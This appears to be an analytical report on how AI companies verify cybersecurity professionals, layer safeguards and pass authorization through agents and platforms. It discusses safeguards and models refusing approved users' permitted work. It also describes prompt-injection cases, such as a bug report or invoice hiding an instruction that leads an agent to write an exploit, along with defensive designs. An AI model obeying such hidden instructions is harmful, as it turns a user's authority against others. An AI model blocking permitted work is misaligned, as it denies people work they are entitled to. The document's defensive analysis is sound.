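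Anthropic is also introducing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search recent activity there for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Warnings go to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the content. This should work well if someone steals the tester's key, because her employer would want to stop the thief and could ask her which requests were hers. It would work less well if Anthropic had approved a criminal organization, since the people reviewing the warnings might be the ones misusing the model.

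OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on the customer's systems or in encrypted storage for which only the customer has the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any risk, but not the text. OpenAI can act on this signal even if the customer is dishonest. But a signal about serious exploit development would fit both the tester's work and a criminal's, and OpenAI's staff couldn't read the requests to tell them apart. The customer can share the relevant material if it appeals.

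OpenAI generally requires this processing for API projects with zero data retention that use GPT-6 Cyber, its most permissive model. Both companies therefore accept that some customers can't let them store data, but want another way to look for misuse across requests.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that any customer can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also block individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

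The tester can also lose access because of something a colleague did. If her employer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend only the person involved, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization.

### Policy or malfunction

The main objection to fixed safeguards is that when a layer is designed to ignore the tester's tier, she may not be able to tell its refusals from those caused by a fault.

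OpenAI tells customers that a refusal can result from a setup error, old credentials, the wrong model name or a policy limit. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may refuse or block some of approved users' allowed work while it refines them. When the tester's request fails, she may not know whether to change a setting, report a bug or stop asking.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems refuse access by default, partly because people quickly notice when a mistake locks them out. But users can recognize the mistake only if they know what they should be able to do. If the tester assumes that a faulty refusal is company policy, she won't report it and engineers may never fix it.

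A company that makes a layer ignore verified status should therefore say so. OpenAI already publishes a table showing which models refuse less at each tier. A similar table could list the categories in which each safeguard layer ignores the tier. Refusal messages could also include a code for the reason: no tier allows the request, the user's tier doesn't allow it, or the system couldn't confirm the user's tier. Only the last reason would suggest a fault in how the system carried her approval.

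Publishing this information might help attackers decide which layer to target. But Saltzer and Schroeder argue that security shouldn't depend on keeping a system's design secret. The company could disclose that a classifier ignores tiers without revealing the classifier's threshold or training examples.

### Honor, ignore or watch more closely

A company has three choices for each layer. It can honor a tier by relaxing the safeguard, ignore the tier, or watch the user more closely because of it. The choice can also vary by subject within a layer. For the tester, a reasonable arrangement would be:

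| Layer | Approved exploit work | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Account gate | Honor: look up her tier | Every user must prove who they are |
| Input classifier | Honor: allow the request | Blocks on prohibited activities and biology |
| Router | Honor: keep the stronger model | Flagged biology requests go to a weaker model |
| Main model | Honor: write the exploit | Refusals of prohibited activities |
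| Output classifier | Honor: allow the code | Blocks on prohibited content |
| Account monitor | Watch more closely | Suspension for breaking the usage policy |

The account gate can accept a user's tier and still apply extra requirements to the people who hold it. By default, OpenAI requires API customers using GPT-6 Cyber to list the network addresses they will connect from. A thief would then need both the tester's key and access to her employer's network. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of requiring two keys.

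The monitor should use her tier to look for activity that doesn't fit her job, such as an exploit for software her employer doesn't use. Suppose this reduced the monitor's misses from 20% to 5%. With the other three layers relaxed, 5% of misuse would get through, still about 31 times the rate with all four layers working normally.

This comparison slightly understates how well the monitor works, because misuse often takes more than one request. If its misses were independent, a monitor that missed 20% of suspicious requests would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But it might not act until after the model had delivered the first exploit.

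Late detection can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an army can change its plans if it knows the enemy has seen them. Similarly, the tester's employer could take a server offline after learning that a thief had an exploit for it. Warning one employer would help much less if thousands of other companies ran the same software.

The nightly program therefore needs a safeguard that acts before anything leaves the company. If a stranger's bug report causes the program to put an exploit in a reply, the layers that accept the team's approval could let it through. A filter that blocked exploit code from leaving the company would stop the reply, whatever the program's tier. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each action against the approved scope beforehand, and to deny it if the check is unavailable. The red team would lose little,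 because the program only needs to send exploits to the test server.

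## Should verified status apply automatically or be selected for each request?

Even if every layer reads the tester's tier correctly, the AI company still has to decide whether the tier covers everything she sends or only the requests for which she selects it. Anthropic applies a tier to everything that comes from an approved account, workspace or role. OpenAI started in much the same way but now expects users to choose when it applies, at least on its newer models.

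### OpenAI's switches

When OpenAI approves the tester's employer for Daybreak, her access doesn't change at first because the controls are off by default. For the API, an owner of the organization has to enable a tier on a particular *project*, a subdivision of the account with its own access keys. For ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, a workspace owner has to enable a tier for a role. Enabling one of these permissions doesn't enable the other.

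The tester then makes a choice of her own. In the Codex app she turns on a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default. In the command-line version she types `/daybreak`. A program that uses OpenAI's Responses interface sets a field called `access_programs.cyber` to one of three values:

| Value | What the program is asking for |
|---|---|
| `standard` | The ordinary safeguards |
| `daybreak_blue` | Fewer refusals on general models that support Blue |
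| `daybreak_red` | Use of the specially trained cyber models |

The field doesn't choose the model. To use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a program has to name that model and also set the field to Red.

If a program leaves the field out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, the request gets standard safeguards. In mid-November, OpenAI described this as a change that began with Terra. Before the change, a request without the field defaulted to the highest Daybreak tier available. "Began with" suggests that later models follow the new rule too, but the November 30 version gives the rule only for Terra and refers developers to model-specific settings. A developer using any other model would be wise to set the field every time.

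### Anthropic's automatic access

When Anthropic approves an individual on a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, it turns the access on automatically. On a Team plan, it does so for every user in the organization. On Enterprise plans and the API, once an administrator assigns the tier to a role or workspace, it applies automatically to every request made there.

The automatic plans can include only Defense Access, the mildest of Anthropic's three tiers. Anthropic requires an administrator to choose where Red Team Access and Specialized Access apply, because these tiers allow the most dangerous help, but the administrator makes that choice once rather than for each request.

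For programs, the two designs are more similar than they seem. Each of Anthropic's tiers belongs in a separate workspace, so a program chooses a tier by using that workspace's credentials. A developer usually makes this choice when setting up the program, while OpenAI's field lets the program choose again with each request.

### From model names to a field

OpenAI moved to the field in stages. In mid-June, it still granted access to a whole organization or workspace, and it told customers to use that organization or workspace only for internal security work. A company that wanted to limit access to certain employees had to arrange a separate organization or workspace with its OpenAI contact.

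The next design appeared on August 7, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Programs could now request Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red by name, as they would a model. Daybreak Red led to a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue was an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards that OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes as "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work". A program could therefore use the name Daybreak Blue to choose safeguards rather than a different model.

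But a program didn't have to use the special name. Around August 20, OpenAI listed both `gpt-daybreak-blue` and plain `gpt-5.6-sol` as ways to reach Blue from a project where an administrator had enabled it. An old program in that project could therefore get relaxed safeguards without changing its request for Sol. The special names also changed. On August 11, OpenAI was calling the alias `daybreak-blue-latest`, and it later added `gpt-` to the front.

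By mid-November, OpenAI was telling developers to send an ordinary model name and set `access_programs.cyber` in the same request. No changelog entry announces or explains the field, so its start date is uncertain. It probably came before October 26, when OpenAI released Terra, since OpenAI contrasted Terra with an earlier default. The Codex toggle may be older. People who sign in with ChatGPT need version 26.908 of the app to use it, and the version numbers appear to follow the calendar. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 26.1111 to November 12, so the toggle would date from early September.

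The field separates the choice of model from the choice of safeguards, and lets a program in an enabled project decline the tier for a single request. Amazon's Bedrock service still uses the older approach, with Blue named `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol`.

### A choice of hats

The field works much like the "switch hats" instruction in Hardy's story. OpenAI's earlier default resembled Tymshare's system before that fix, because a program that specified nothing got the highest tier open to it. With Terra, such a program gets the same access as any member of the public.

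Choosing a hat doesn't give a program any authority it lacks. Anyone can type `daybreak_red`, but it has no use without a key from a project that has the tier. The combinations for Terra, in an organization with the necessary approval, are:

| Project that issued the key | Field in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak off | A Daybreak tier | No relaxed safeguards |
| Daybreak on | Left out | Standard safeguards |
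| Daybreak on | `standard` | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak on | An enabled Daybreak tier | Fewer refusals |

The key grants the authority, and the field only selects it for a given request. The field therefore offers almost no protection against theft, because someone who steals the tester's key can set the field as easily as she can.

Hardy complained that nothing kept a file's name and its permission consistent, and the same problem arises here because the field has to match the model. Even an organization with Red approval must use `daybreak_blue` for GPT-6 Sol and `daybreak_red` for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer who reasonably assumes that the higher tier includes the lower one will send the wrong value for GPT-6 Sol.

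The user's choice also doesn't fully determine the result. According to the November 30 version of OpenAI's overview, the company can reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra for someone who turns on Blue, but only if the person's organization has Red approval. Two testers could both turn on Blue, ask the model the same question and get different answers because only one tester's organization has that approval. This inconsistency makes the user's choice harder to reason about.

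### Why the default project is off limits

OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on an API organization's default project, and Anthropic doesn't allow its cyber tiers on the default workspace. These defaults receive requests when nobody has chosen a project or workspace. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives no reason for the restriction. Anthropic mentions its rule while explaining how to keep customer traffic separate from security work, so that separation is probably the purpose.

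A default project tends to accumulate unsorted work, such as a two-year-old script, a weekend experiment, or a support chatbot that predates the security team. If an administrator could enable Red there with one click, all of it would become eligible for Red. Under the older rule for a missing field, it would also have started using Red, because its authors had never heard of Daybreak and wouldn't have known to set the field. The ban means someone must first create or choose a named project and move the right work into it.

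The ban doesn't prevent an administrator from choosing an unsuitable project. A company could still enable Daybreak on a named project that also answers customers' questions, although OpenAI's rules forbid that use. For ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI has no such ban and instead tells workspace owners to turn both tiers off in the default settings, then turn on the approved one for a particular role.

Anthropic's Team plans have no equivalent of a named workspace, so Team customers can't follow Anthropic's advice to give no tier to employees outside security and related work. If a company of forty people with two security staff is approved, its accountant also gets Defense Access, and the relaxed safeguards apply when she asks Claude to summarize an emailed invoice. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction about malware, the safeguards are slightly less likely to stop it. The restriction to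 Defense Access limits the added risk, but the accountant gains nothing from having that access.

### Forgetting to ask

The case for automatic status is that nobody can forget to use it. Suppose the tester's team has a program that worked well with an older model, and a developer moves it to Terra by changing only the model's name. If the program never set the field, it now gets standard safeguards, even though every approval is still in place and the key is still valid.

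The team might not notice for some time. Most of the program's requests don't need the tier, so they still succeed, and OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. When an exploit request finally fails, the team may mistake the refusal for OpenAI's policy on exploits. The refusal actually results from a dropped authorization, caused partly by the customer's own code.

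Older software makes the problem harder to avoid. Codex's command-line version needs release 0.163.0 or later to turn Daybreak on for a request. On older releases, earlier models keep their previous behavior, but Terra doesn't relax its safeguards automatically. The Chat Completions interface can't select a tier for Terra. A team that pins its software to an old version can therefore have automatic access on an earlier model but not on Terra.

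OpenAI did not keep all of its own instructions up to date. In mid-November, its onboarding guide said that people who sign in to Codex with an API key had no separate Daybreak control, but its troubleshooting guide said the toggle was available to them from version 26.1013.0 of the app. A tester who followed the onboarding guide wouldn't look for the toggle she needed.

These failures have a simple remedy. Each response could state which tier the company had applied, and a refusal could include a reason code showing that the project has Red access but the request didn't select it. The tester would then be able to correct the request in a minute.

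### Asking for less

Explicit selection is most useful when one program does several kinds of work. The red team's nightly program reads bug reports from strangers and also writes exploits to reproduce them. With the field, the team can split this into two requests:

| Step | Input | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the version number and affected page | The stranger's full report | `standard` |
| Write a test exploit | The team's instruction and the checked facts | `daybreak_red` |

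If the report contains a hidden request for an exploit, that text reaches a model with ordinary safeguards. Under a workspace-wide tier, both steps would run with relaxed safeguards unless the team moved the first step to a different workspace. Anthropic's design allows this, but it requires a second set of credentials and more administration, so a busy team is more likely to skip it.

The field also makes the logs more informative. With automatic status, a log can show that a request came from a Red Team workspace, which is true of every request sent from there. With the field, it can also show whether the program requested the tier. An exploit request marked `standard` would deserve attention, because the team had written that step without expecting to need exploits. A missing field probably indicates old software, which is a good reason for programs to send `standard` explicitly even where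 omitting the field has the same effect.

Per-request choices tend to become permanent, though. Codex lets users set `daybreak=true` in a configuration file, which will tempt testers who keep forgetting to type `/daybreak`. Release notes that Releasebot collected on November 18 also refer to "saved Daybreak choices", which Codex applies to the helper agents it starts. Once someone has saved the choice, it covers unrelated work much as Anthropic's workspace setting does. The log will still show a selected tier, even though nobody chose it for that particular request.

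For exploit development and other offensive work, it seems better to default to standard access and let users select verified status when they need it. The specialists who do this work have administrators to support them and can manage one more setting if the error messages are clear. The case is weaker for an independent researcher with Defense Access, who has no colleagues or customers who might also receive the verified tier. Forgetting to turn the setting on may cause that researcher more trouble than the setting prevents, so Anthropic's automatic access makes more sense there than for a forty-person Team plan.

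### What would settle it

The setup guides don't include error rates for either default, so this judgment is based on how the systems work. To see which figures matter, suppose an approved workspace sends 10,000 requests a month, 500 of which need the tier. These numbers and the rates below are invented.

With automatic status, the other 9,500 requests also run with relaxed safeguards. If one in 100,000 of them contains a harmful instruction that the standard safeguards would have stopped, the workspace has about 1.1 incidents a year. With explicit selection, if programs omit the field on 2% of the requests that need it, the workspace loses 120 valid authorizations a year.

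On these figures, automatic status is better only if one incident does less harm than about 105 dropped authorizations. If harmful instructions were ten times as common, the break-even point would fall to about 11. The calculation makes explicit selection look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out cases where programs select a tier they don't need. It also treats omissions as scattered, but they are probably concentrated, with most teams having none and one team with an old client omitting the field every time until somebody noticed.

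The companies could measure much of this without changing anyone's access. The software around a classifier can record what it would have done under the other default. Anthropic could count the requests from approved workspaces that standard safeguards would have blocked, then have reviewers check a sample to see whether an approved person had wanted the answer. OpenAI could look for requests that failed without the field and were resent with it minutes later, a strong sign that someone had forgotten to include it. Trained refusals are harder to compare this way because the company would have to run the model twice.

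OpenAI can use its existing records to make a rough comparison between Terra and the older models whose default was the highest tier. It wouldn't be a fair test, because the models refuse different things and customers may use them for different work. A better test would randomly assign the default to newly enabled projects, tell their administrators which one they had, and count both kinds of error for a few months. It should also record how long each error lasted, since a team may report a refusal the same day, while a chatbot with permissions meant for writing exploits could run for months before anyone complained.

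## Whose authorization counts when agents and platforms stand in between?

So far, the tester has sent requests herself or through a program her team wrote. Many people reach AI models through a product that another company sells. Suppose a security company with Red Team Access sells a website scanner with a chat box. When a customer types a question, the scanner sends it to the AI company under the security company's key. The account gate finds a valid key with a genuine tier, and nothing in the request shows that a customer wrote it.

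This is the closest AI parallel to Hardy's compiler. The scanner corresponds to the compiler, and its tier corresponds to the compiler's home files license. The scanner may have a legitimate need for its tier, just as the compiler needed its license to save statistics.

### Work for customers

By default, Anthropic's tiers cover only security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A company that wants to use its tier for customers has to apply again, once for each service or product. Anthropic divides these into three kinds:

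| Kind | How customers use it | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The company's staff operate the model and give customers finished work that staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | Customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Customers use a product without those limits, for example a chatbot | Closed for now |

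The scanner's chat box makes it an unconstrained product, so the security company can't currently get approval for it. The company could replace the chat box with a "scan" button and turn the model's findings into a standard report. The scanner would still be a product, since Anthropic counts a tool as one even if customers can only trigger or configure it, but it would be a constrained product. The company would have to run it with Defense Access, even though its own staff have Red Team Access. For customers who want a full penetration test, the company could apply to offer a managed service, where its testers write the exploits and the customer receives the findings.

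These categories roughly follow how much the customer can influence the model. In a managed service, an employee reads the customer's request first and can refuse to attack a server that belongs to someone else. A button gives the customer much less influence than a chat box, but it gives some. Rajani and colleagues' switch example showed that an outsider can affect what a deputy writes without supplying any of the text. Hiding the raw output adds a second protection, because even if a customer got the model to write an exploit, it shouldn't appear in the report.

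OpenAI's basic rule is stricter. It limits customers to internal use of Daybreak and forbids them to resell it, embed it in a product or relay other people's requests through it. Companies that want to serve outsiders must join the *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, which offers two options much like Anthropic's. Partners can build the model into products with bounded workflows and curated outputs, or have their own trained staff operate it as a managed service.

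OpenAI's rules don't clearly cover penetration testing firms, which test other people's systems for paying customers. A Daybreak customer may test systems it doesn't own if the owner has explicitly authorized the test, but it may not use Daybreak in customer-facing workflows. A penetration testing firm would be wise to ask OpenAI whether it needs the partner program before it starts.

The companies mostly can't enforce these rules technically, because a request from an approved company's customer can look identical to one from its employee when both arrive under the same key. They instead rely on penalties to make approved companies enforce the rules. Anthropic can remove a company that serves customers without approval. OpenAI requires most of its customers to cover what it owes third parties if someone uses their approved credentials in a way that breaks the program's terms, and the usual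 limits on a customer's liability don't apply. The security company therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its chat box away from its tier.

### Who loses access

The tester can lose access because of a customer's requests as well as a colleague's, even when the customer's product has only standard safeguards. If the scanner runs on an OpenAI model in the same organization as the red team's project, one customer's suspicious requests may lead OpenAI to suspend everyone in that organization.

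The separate user identifiers that can prevent this go in a field called `safety_identifier`. With each request, the scanner includes a stable code for the customer who wrote it, such as a hash of the customer's email address. OpenAI can then suspend only the customer responsible, without learning who it is.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It also describes a harsher penalty than the temporary suspensions for suspicious cyber activity. When OpenAI was highly confident that a user had broken its policies, it would block the user's identifier from its models, and as of June it had no way to unblock one. OpenAI also asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account would normally get a new identifier.

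The identifier is a label that OpenAI accepts from the scanner without checking it, and it grants no permissions. That is good enough for assigning blame, since a company that mislabels its customers mostly hurts itself, but not for granting a tier, because a careless or dishonest platform could attach a verified customer's identifier to anyone's request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a service that passes such labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Platforms can therefore already tell AI companies which user sent a request, but they would need something harder to fake to pass along an approval.

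### Approved people in other companies' tools

The opposite fault affects people who deserve approval but use a model through somebody else's tool. The coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor both offer Claude to their subscribers. A Copilot user tried to submit Anthropic's verification form, but it required an Anthropic organization ID. In the discussion *github copilot organization id for Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, another user explained that Copilot subscribers don't have one because their requests go through GitHub's service, so Anthropic sees GitHub as the customer. The person who replied didn't appear to speak for either company, but Cursor users were having the same problem.

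In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that Anthropic's safeguards blocked most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had told the developer to ask Cursor about verification, but the developer couldn't find a way to verify in Cursor. This kind of dropped authorization is harder to fix than a faulty classifier because even if Anthropic checked the developer thoroughly, it had no account on which to record the result.

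Cursor let large customers apply for the tier on behalf of a particular group of employees. If Anthropic had approved Cursor itself, every Cursor subscriber would have had the tier. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that Cursor only helps with the application and that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic. A June copy of the same page, Tech Dev Notes' *pages/account/enterprise/cyber-safeguards.txt* (2026), adds that Cursor checked for Anthropic's decision every two hours. After approval, an administrator could turn on a "Cyber" option for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that only members of the group could use. Cursor couldn't honor its usual privacy settings for requests made with this option, because Anthropic's program required data retention.

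This arrangement covered only Enterprise plans. In another forum thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, Cursor told a user that people on individual plans couldn't take part.

Anthropic now offers account linking as a more general remedy. The tester asks the maker of her coding tool for an enrollment link, opens it, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and confirms that the profile in the tool is hers. She can then apply and, if Anthropic approves her, turn on her tier for that tool. The approval belongs to an Anthropic account, even though her requests arrive through another company. Linking works for Defense Access and Red Team Access but not for Specialized Access.

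The tester still depends on the tool's maker, because only the maker can provide the link and some makers don't support the program. With each request, the tool must also identify the user's linked profile to Anthropic. If it identifies the wrong profile or none, it could give another subscriber her tier or leave her with standard safeguards even though her account is linked correctly.

### Passing on a request without passing on the key

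The simplest way for the coding tool to show whose request it is sending would be to store and use the tester's own access key. Anthropic would then find her tier without any special arrangement. But the key would let the tool do anything she could do, and Anthropic couldn't tell her requests from the tool's.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, forbids a server from forwarding the tokens it receives to other services (*Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). A server may accept only tokens issued specifically for it. To call another service, it must use a separate token issued by that service's own authorization system.

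Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives several reasons against a service forwarding a token it receives to a second service. The second service may have limits or monitoring that depend on who the token was meant for. Its logs may also attribute the forwarded request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, someone who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

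A server that can't forward a token can exchange it for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (IETF RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the usual way to do this. The server sends the user's token to a token service and asks for one that works at the next service. The reply can take two forms.

With *impersonation*, the new token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't distinguish the program from the person. If the tester's agent wrote exploits all night this way, the account monitor would record the activity as the tester's own.

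With *delegation*, the new token keeps the user as its subject and identifies the program working for her in a field called `act`, short for "actor". The token below is for a case where the tester used a coding tool, the tool started an agent, and the agent called the model. The field names are real, but the values are invented.

```
{
  "iss":   "https://tokens.ai-company.example",  // issuer
  "aud":   "https://model.ai-company.example",   // intended recipient
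  "exp":   1796464920,                           // expiry
  "sub":   "tester-0412",                        // on whose behalf
  "scope": "cyber.validate-exploit",             // what it permits
  "act": {
    "sub": "bug-agent",                          // acting now
    "act": { "sub": "coding-tool" }              // acted earlier
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and the inner one names the actor before it. A longer chain would have more layers. The tester's original token can also include a `may_act` field that names a program allowed to act for her, so the token service can refuse any other program that tries to exchange her token.

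Delegation suits layered safeguards better because different layers need information about different parties. The layers that decide whether to allow an exploit need the tester's tier. The monitor also needs an indication that an agent is sending the requests, since four hundred in a night would be unusual for a person but not for a program.

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires the recipient to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. In the example, the AI company could consider the tester and the agent but would have to ignore the coding tool. If the tool's own permissions matter, the token service must account for them beforehand and put the result in the `scope` field.

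Two newer proposals, both individual drafts, extend this design to AI agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would keep the subject and the original actor fixed while a request passes through a company's internal services, and would let the request's scope narrow but never widen. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards don't define one consistent way to describe who is acting for whom when agents work across several organizations. A coding tool and an AI company can agree on their own format today, but the tool may need a different one for the next AI company.

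### Combining three sets of permissions

Naming everyone involved doesn't settle whose permissions apply. Suppose a hospital analyst uses a bug-checking agent on a security company's platform, and all three have different permissions. The agent can help develop exploits because the platform also offers it to professional red teams.

| Task | Analyst | Agent | Platform | Using the platform's alone | Using the intersection |
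|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate a vulnerability | yes | yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| Develop an exploit | no | yes | yes | allowed | blocked |
| Analyze malware | yes | no | yes | allowed | blocked |
| Reverse-engineer firmware | yes | yes | no | blocked | blocked |

If the AI company checks only the platform's permissions, the analyst can develop exploits even though nobody approved her for that, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. The agent can also analyze malware even though its builders limited it to other work. The company can prevent both by allowing only what the platform, the agent and the analyst are all permitted to do (the *intersection* of their permissions), so that no party gains permissions by working through another.

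In the last row, the intersection rules out firmware work even though the hospital has approval for it and the agent is set up to do it, because the platform's maker never applied for that permission. If the platform only relays the analyst's requests, its own approval shouldn't matter. For a coding tool with no tier at all, the intersection would be empty for every user, however well verified. Account linking makes sense only if the AI company ignores the tool's tier and checks instead whether the tool may pass along the user's tier.

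The intersection also fails when the platform does work of its own. Tymshare's compiler had to write to a statistics file that customers had no right to change. If the operating system had allowed only what both the customer and the compiler could do, the billing file would have been safe, but the compiler couldn't have recorded any statistics. Similarly, a managed service's customer may have no tier but still receive a report that took several exploits to produce. Anthropic allows this because the service's own staff chose the requests.

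So the intersection should include the permissions of whoever chose the request and of the program carrying it out. It should leave out a company that only transmits the request and a customer who only receives the finished work. For the hospital analyst, this means allowing only what both she and the agent are permitted to do, which restores the firmware work and still blocks the exploit.

Even then, an intersection would lose some valid permissions, because it excludes any entry missing from one of the records. If the analyst's employer calls a task "exploit validation" and the platform lists it as "vulnerability validation", a computer will find no match. The analyst will get a refusal that is hard to trace, since each record looks correct by itself.

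### Block and Uber

Two large companies have built systems of this kind for their own staff. *Who's Asking?*, from the payments company Block, describes the company's system. An engineer there might ask an agent to investigate an outage. If the agent used its own permissions, it would need enough to serve everyone at the company, and any user might gain permissions they don't have themselves. If it took on the engineer's identity, other systems couldn't apply stricter rules to software than to people.

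Block's system starts with a short-lived signed token that identifies the engineer. For longer work, the agent's software exchanges this token for one that also names the software in an `act` field. A separate database records what the engineer has agreed to let that software do. For instance, she might let it read build results and draft a change but not deploy it to production. When the agent calls another service, the system allows only what the engineer can currently do and has agreed to delegate.

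If the engineer loses a permission, the agent loses it too, even though her consent is still on file. If a delegated token has no consent record, the agent can do nothing with it. That is the safe choice, but it makes a lost record look the same as a refusal to delegate. Block applies these limits only after the exchange, so an ordinary short request carries the engineer's identity without the record of what she agreed to.

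When one Uber agent passed work to another, Uber lost track of who had started the job. If an engineer asked one agent about a false alarm and another agent then proposed a change to the alarm's settings, the proposal identified that agent but not the engineer. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber now issues a new token for every step. Each token works at one destination, expires within minutes and lists everyone involved so far, beginning with the engineer. Before issuing a token, the token service checks a registry to confirm that the agent belongs on the machine making the request.

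Uber based its tokens on RFC 8693 but put the whole chain of actors in one list. Services can consider every actor in that list when deciding what to allow, whereas the standard has them ignore the earlier ones. This gives Uber more control, but other companies' software won't necessarily understand the format.

The extra step adds little time. Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of token exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds, and a graph covering several days in spring shows this 99th-percentile time below 10 milliseconds most of the time. At 40 milliseconds each, 30 exchanges in a row would add 1.2 seconds to a task. That excludes the policy checks that follow each exchange, but an agent that makes 30 calls will usually spend far longer waiting for the model. Block reports no comparable figure.

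Speed is therefore a weak reason for a platform to use its own key without identifying the user. Getting every agent to use the exchange seems to be the larger problem. Thousands of Uber's agents use the system, but Uber is still converting some older ones, and an agent that skips the exchange breaks the chain for every later step. Uber could build the exchange into the software kit its own programmers use, but an AI company can't do that for every tool that resells its models.

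### Instructions inside documents

Even a perfect chain of tokens records only who asked for the work. If the tester's agent reads a bug report with a hidden instruction, like the one sent to the nightly program, and follows it, the resulting requests still carry the correct names and tier. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, the stranger who wrote the report uses the tester's authority.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which databases mistook text from users for commands. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives commands and other text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Training and careful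 labeling make it less likely to mistake other text for a command, but they don't create a firm boundary between the two.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare could have fully repaired its compiler by giving it a separate permission for each file, because the compiler's code already kept the statistics apart from the customer's output. A language model has no such separation. The post advises designers to assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can, to limit those tools with ordinary software, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

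The post also recommends a simple rule that came out of a 2025 conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. In effect, this adds the author to the intersection:

```
before reading:   tester ∩ agent
after reading:    tester ∩ agent ∩ author of the report
```

The stranger has no tier, so the agent has none either once it opens the report. If the report hides a request for an exploit, the standard safeguards apply. To enforce this rule, ordinary software only has to track what the model has read, which is much easier than tracing how each sentence affected the answer. The model doesn't have to recognize the hidden instruction, and nobody has to know whether the report contains one.

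In security work, though, the rule would discard much valid authority. Malware analysts read code that criminals wrote, and incident responders read logs full of an intruder's commands. These are among the main jobs Anthropic created Defense Access for. Under a strict version of the rule, an analyst would lose her tier as soon as she gave the model something that required it.

A better version would separate what the model may write from what it may do. After the agent reads hostile material, it could still discuss exploits with the tester under her authorization, but lose permission to send messages, run code or contact other systems. If a hidden instruction then made it write an exploit, the exploit would be shown to the tester, whom the AI company had already approved to see one. The instruction could still distort the analysis, for example by making malware seem harmless, so she would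 need to check any conclusion before acting on it.

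## How often are verified users still blocked, and at what cost?

When the tester's request fails despite her approval, someone at her company may have chosen the wrong setting, a classifier may have misfired, or the AI company may have decided that no tier covers her request. The system is working as intended only in the last case. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that approved users will run into the first two problems, but neither company's support guide gives a rate.

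### Where approvals get lost

The table combines the points where a verified user's authorization can be lost, as listed in OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak and Anthropic's guide to its verification program.

| Where | How a valid approval loses its effect | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Individual account | The user turns off a required security setting | OpenAI |
| Organization | The request comes from an organization other than the approved one | Both |
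| Project or workspace | A program moves to a new project but keeps its old key | OpenAI |
| Role | The user has a built-in role, and only custom roles carry the tier | Anthropic |
| Seats | One person too many suspends every workspace | Anthropic |
| Network | The request for GPT-6 Cyber comes from an unlisted address | OpenAI |
| Request | The program doesn't select the tier | OpenAI |
| Classifier | The filter blocks work that the tier allows | Both |
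| Router | A weaker model answers | OpenAI |
| Trained refusal | The model declines work that the tier allows | Both |

Most of these are settings, and some can fail because of a change that seems unrelated to security. For example, if the tester's employer has filled all 75 seats of Red Team Access and then promotes an IT manager to administrator, every tester loses access until someone gives up a seat, because administrators also take up seats.

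A wrong setting causes a failure every time, so it can be found. A classifier may block one exploit and allow the next, which makes it harder to tell whether a block is a fault or a policy. Anthropic's FAQ entry for people who are "approved" but "still blocked" lists three things to confirm: that an administrator has assigned the tier, that they are in the right workspace, and that the work falls within the tier. It gives no next step for people who pass all three checks.

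OpenAI also found and corrected a technical fault in its verification process, and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. Those users must reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI apologized for what it called "our error", but didn't publish the number of accounts.

### The search for a rate

OpenAI says it expects its API safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", which is the closest thing to a general figure. That traffic comes from all customers, most of whom never ask for an exploit, so the safeguards could still affect a large share of a security tester's requests.

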